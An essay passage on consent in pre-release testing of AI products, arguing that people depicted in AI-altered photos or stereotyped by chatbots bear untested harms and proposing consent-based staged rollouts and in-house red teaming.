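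### People who never agreed to the test

If some harms appear only in mass use, the public will always be part of the test. The same is true of medicines, which can have side effects too rare for any trial to detect. Doctors prescribe them anyway because the patients stand to benefit. A company can also argue that delay is bad for people who would benefit from the product.

But a patient in a drug trial agrees to take part, knows about it and can leave. ChatGPT's users accept its terms, though few of them would know that they had received a trial version. A woman whose photograph is altered has agreed to nothing and gains nothing. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta did not notify people when others used their accounts to make pictures, so the account holders couldn't have reported a fault.

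When a feature makes pictures of real people, a company should first limit whose pictures it can make, then widen that group in stages. An ordinary staged release limits only who can use the feature, so it doesn't help the people who appear in the pictures. Meta could have invited 10,000 adults to let others use their photos, told them about every picture and given them a way to object. Volunteers are probably more relaxed about their image than most people, so the company would also need red teamers to imitate a hostile former partner, using photos of adults who had agreed to that.

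Replay avoids part of the problem, since only the developer's software processes the new answers. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The relatives and colleagues those people wrote about had no such choice, although OpenAI removed identifying details.

Consent can't work in the same way for stereotypes, because no company could ask ten million Roma people whether it may release a chatbot that might insult them. But the company can still avoid exposing them to harms it could have found itself. A large developer could spend a few days asking the chatbot about Roma people, in several languages, at almost no cost. If it waits for complaints instead, it leaves this testing to the people the chatbot insults, without paying them.
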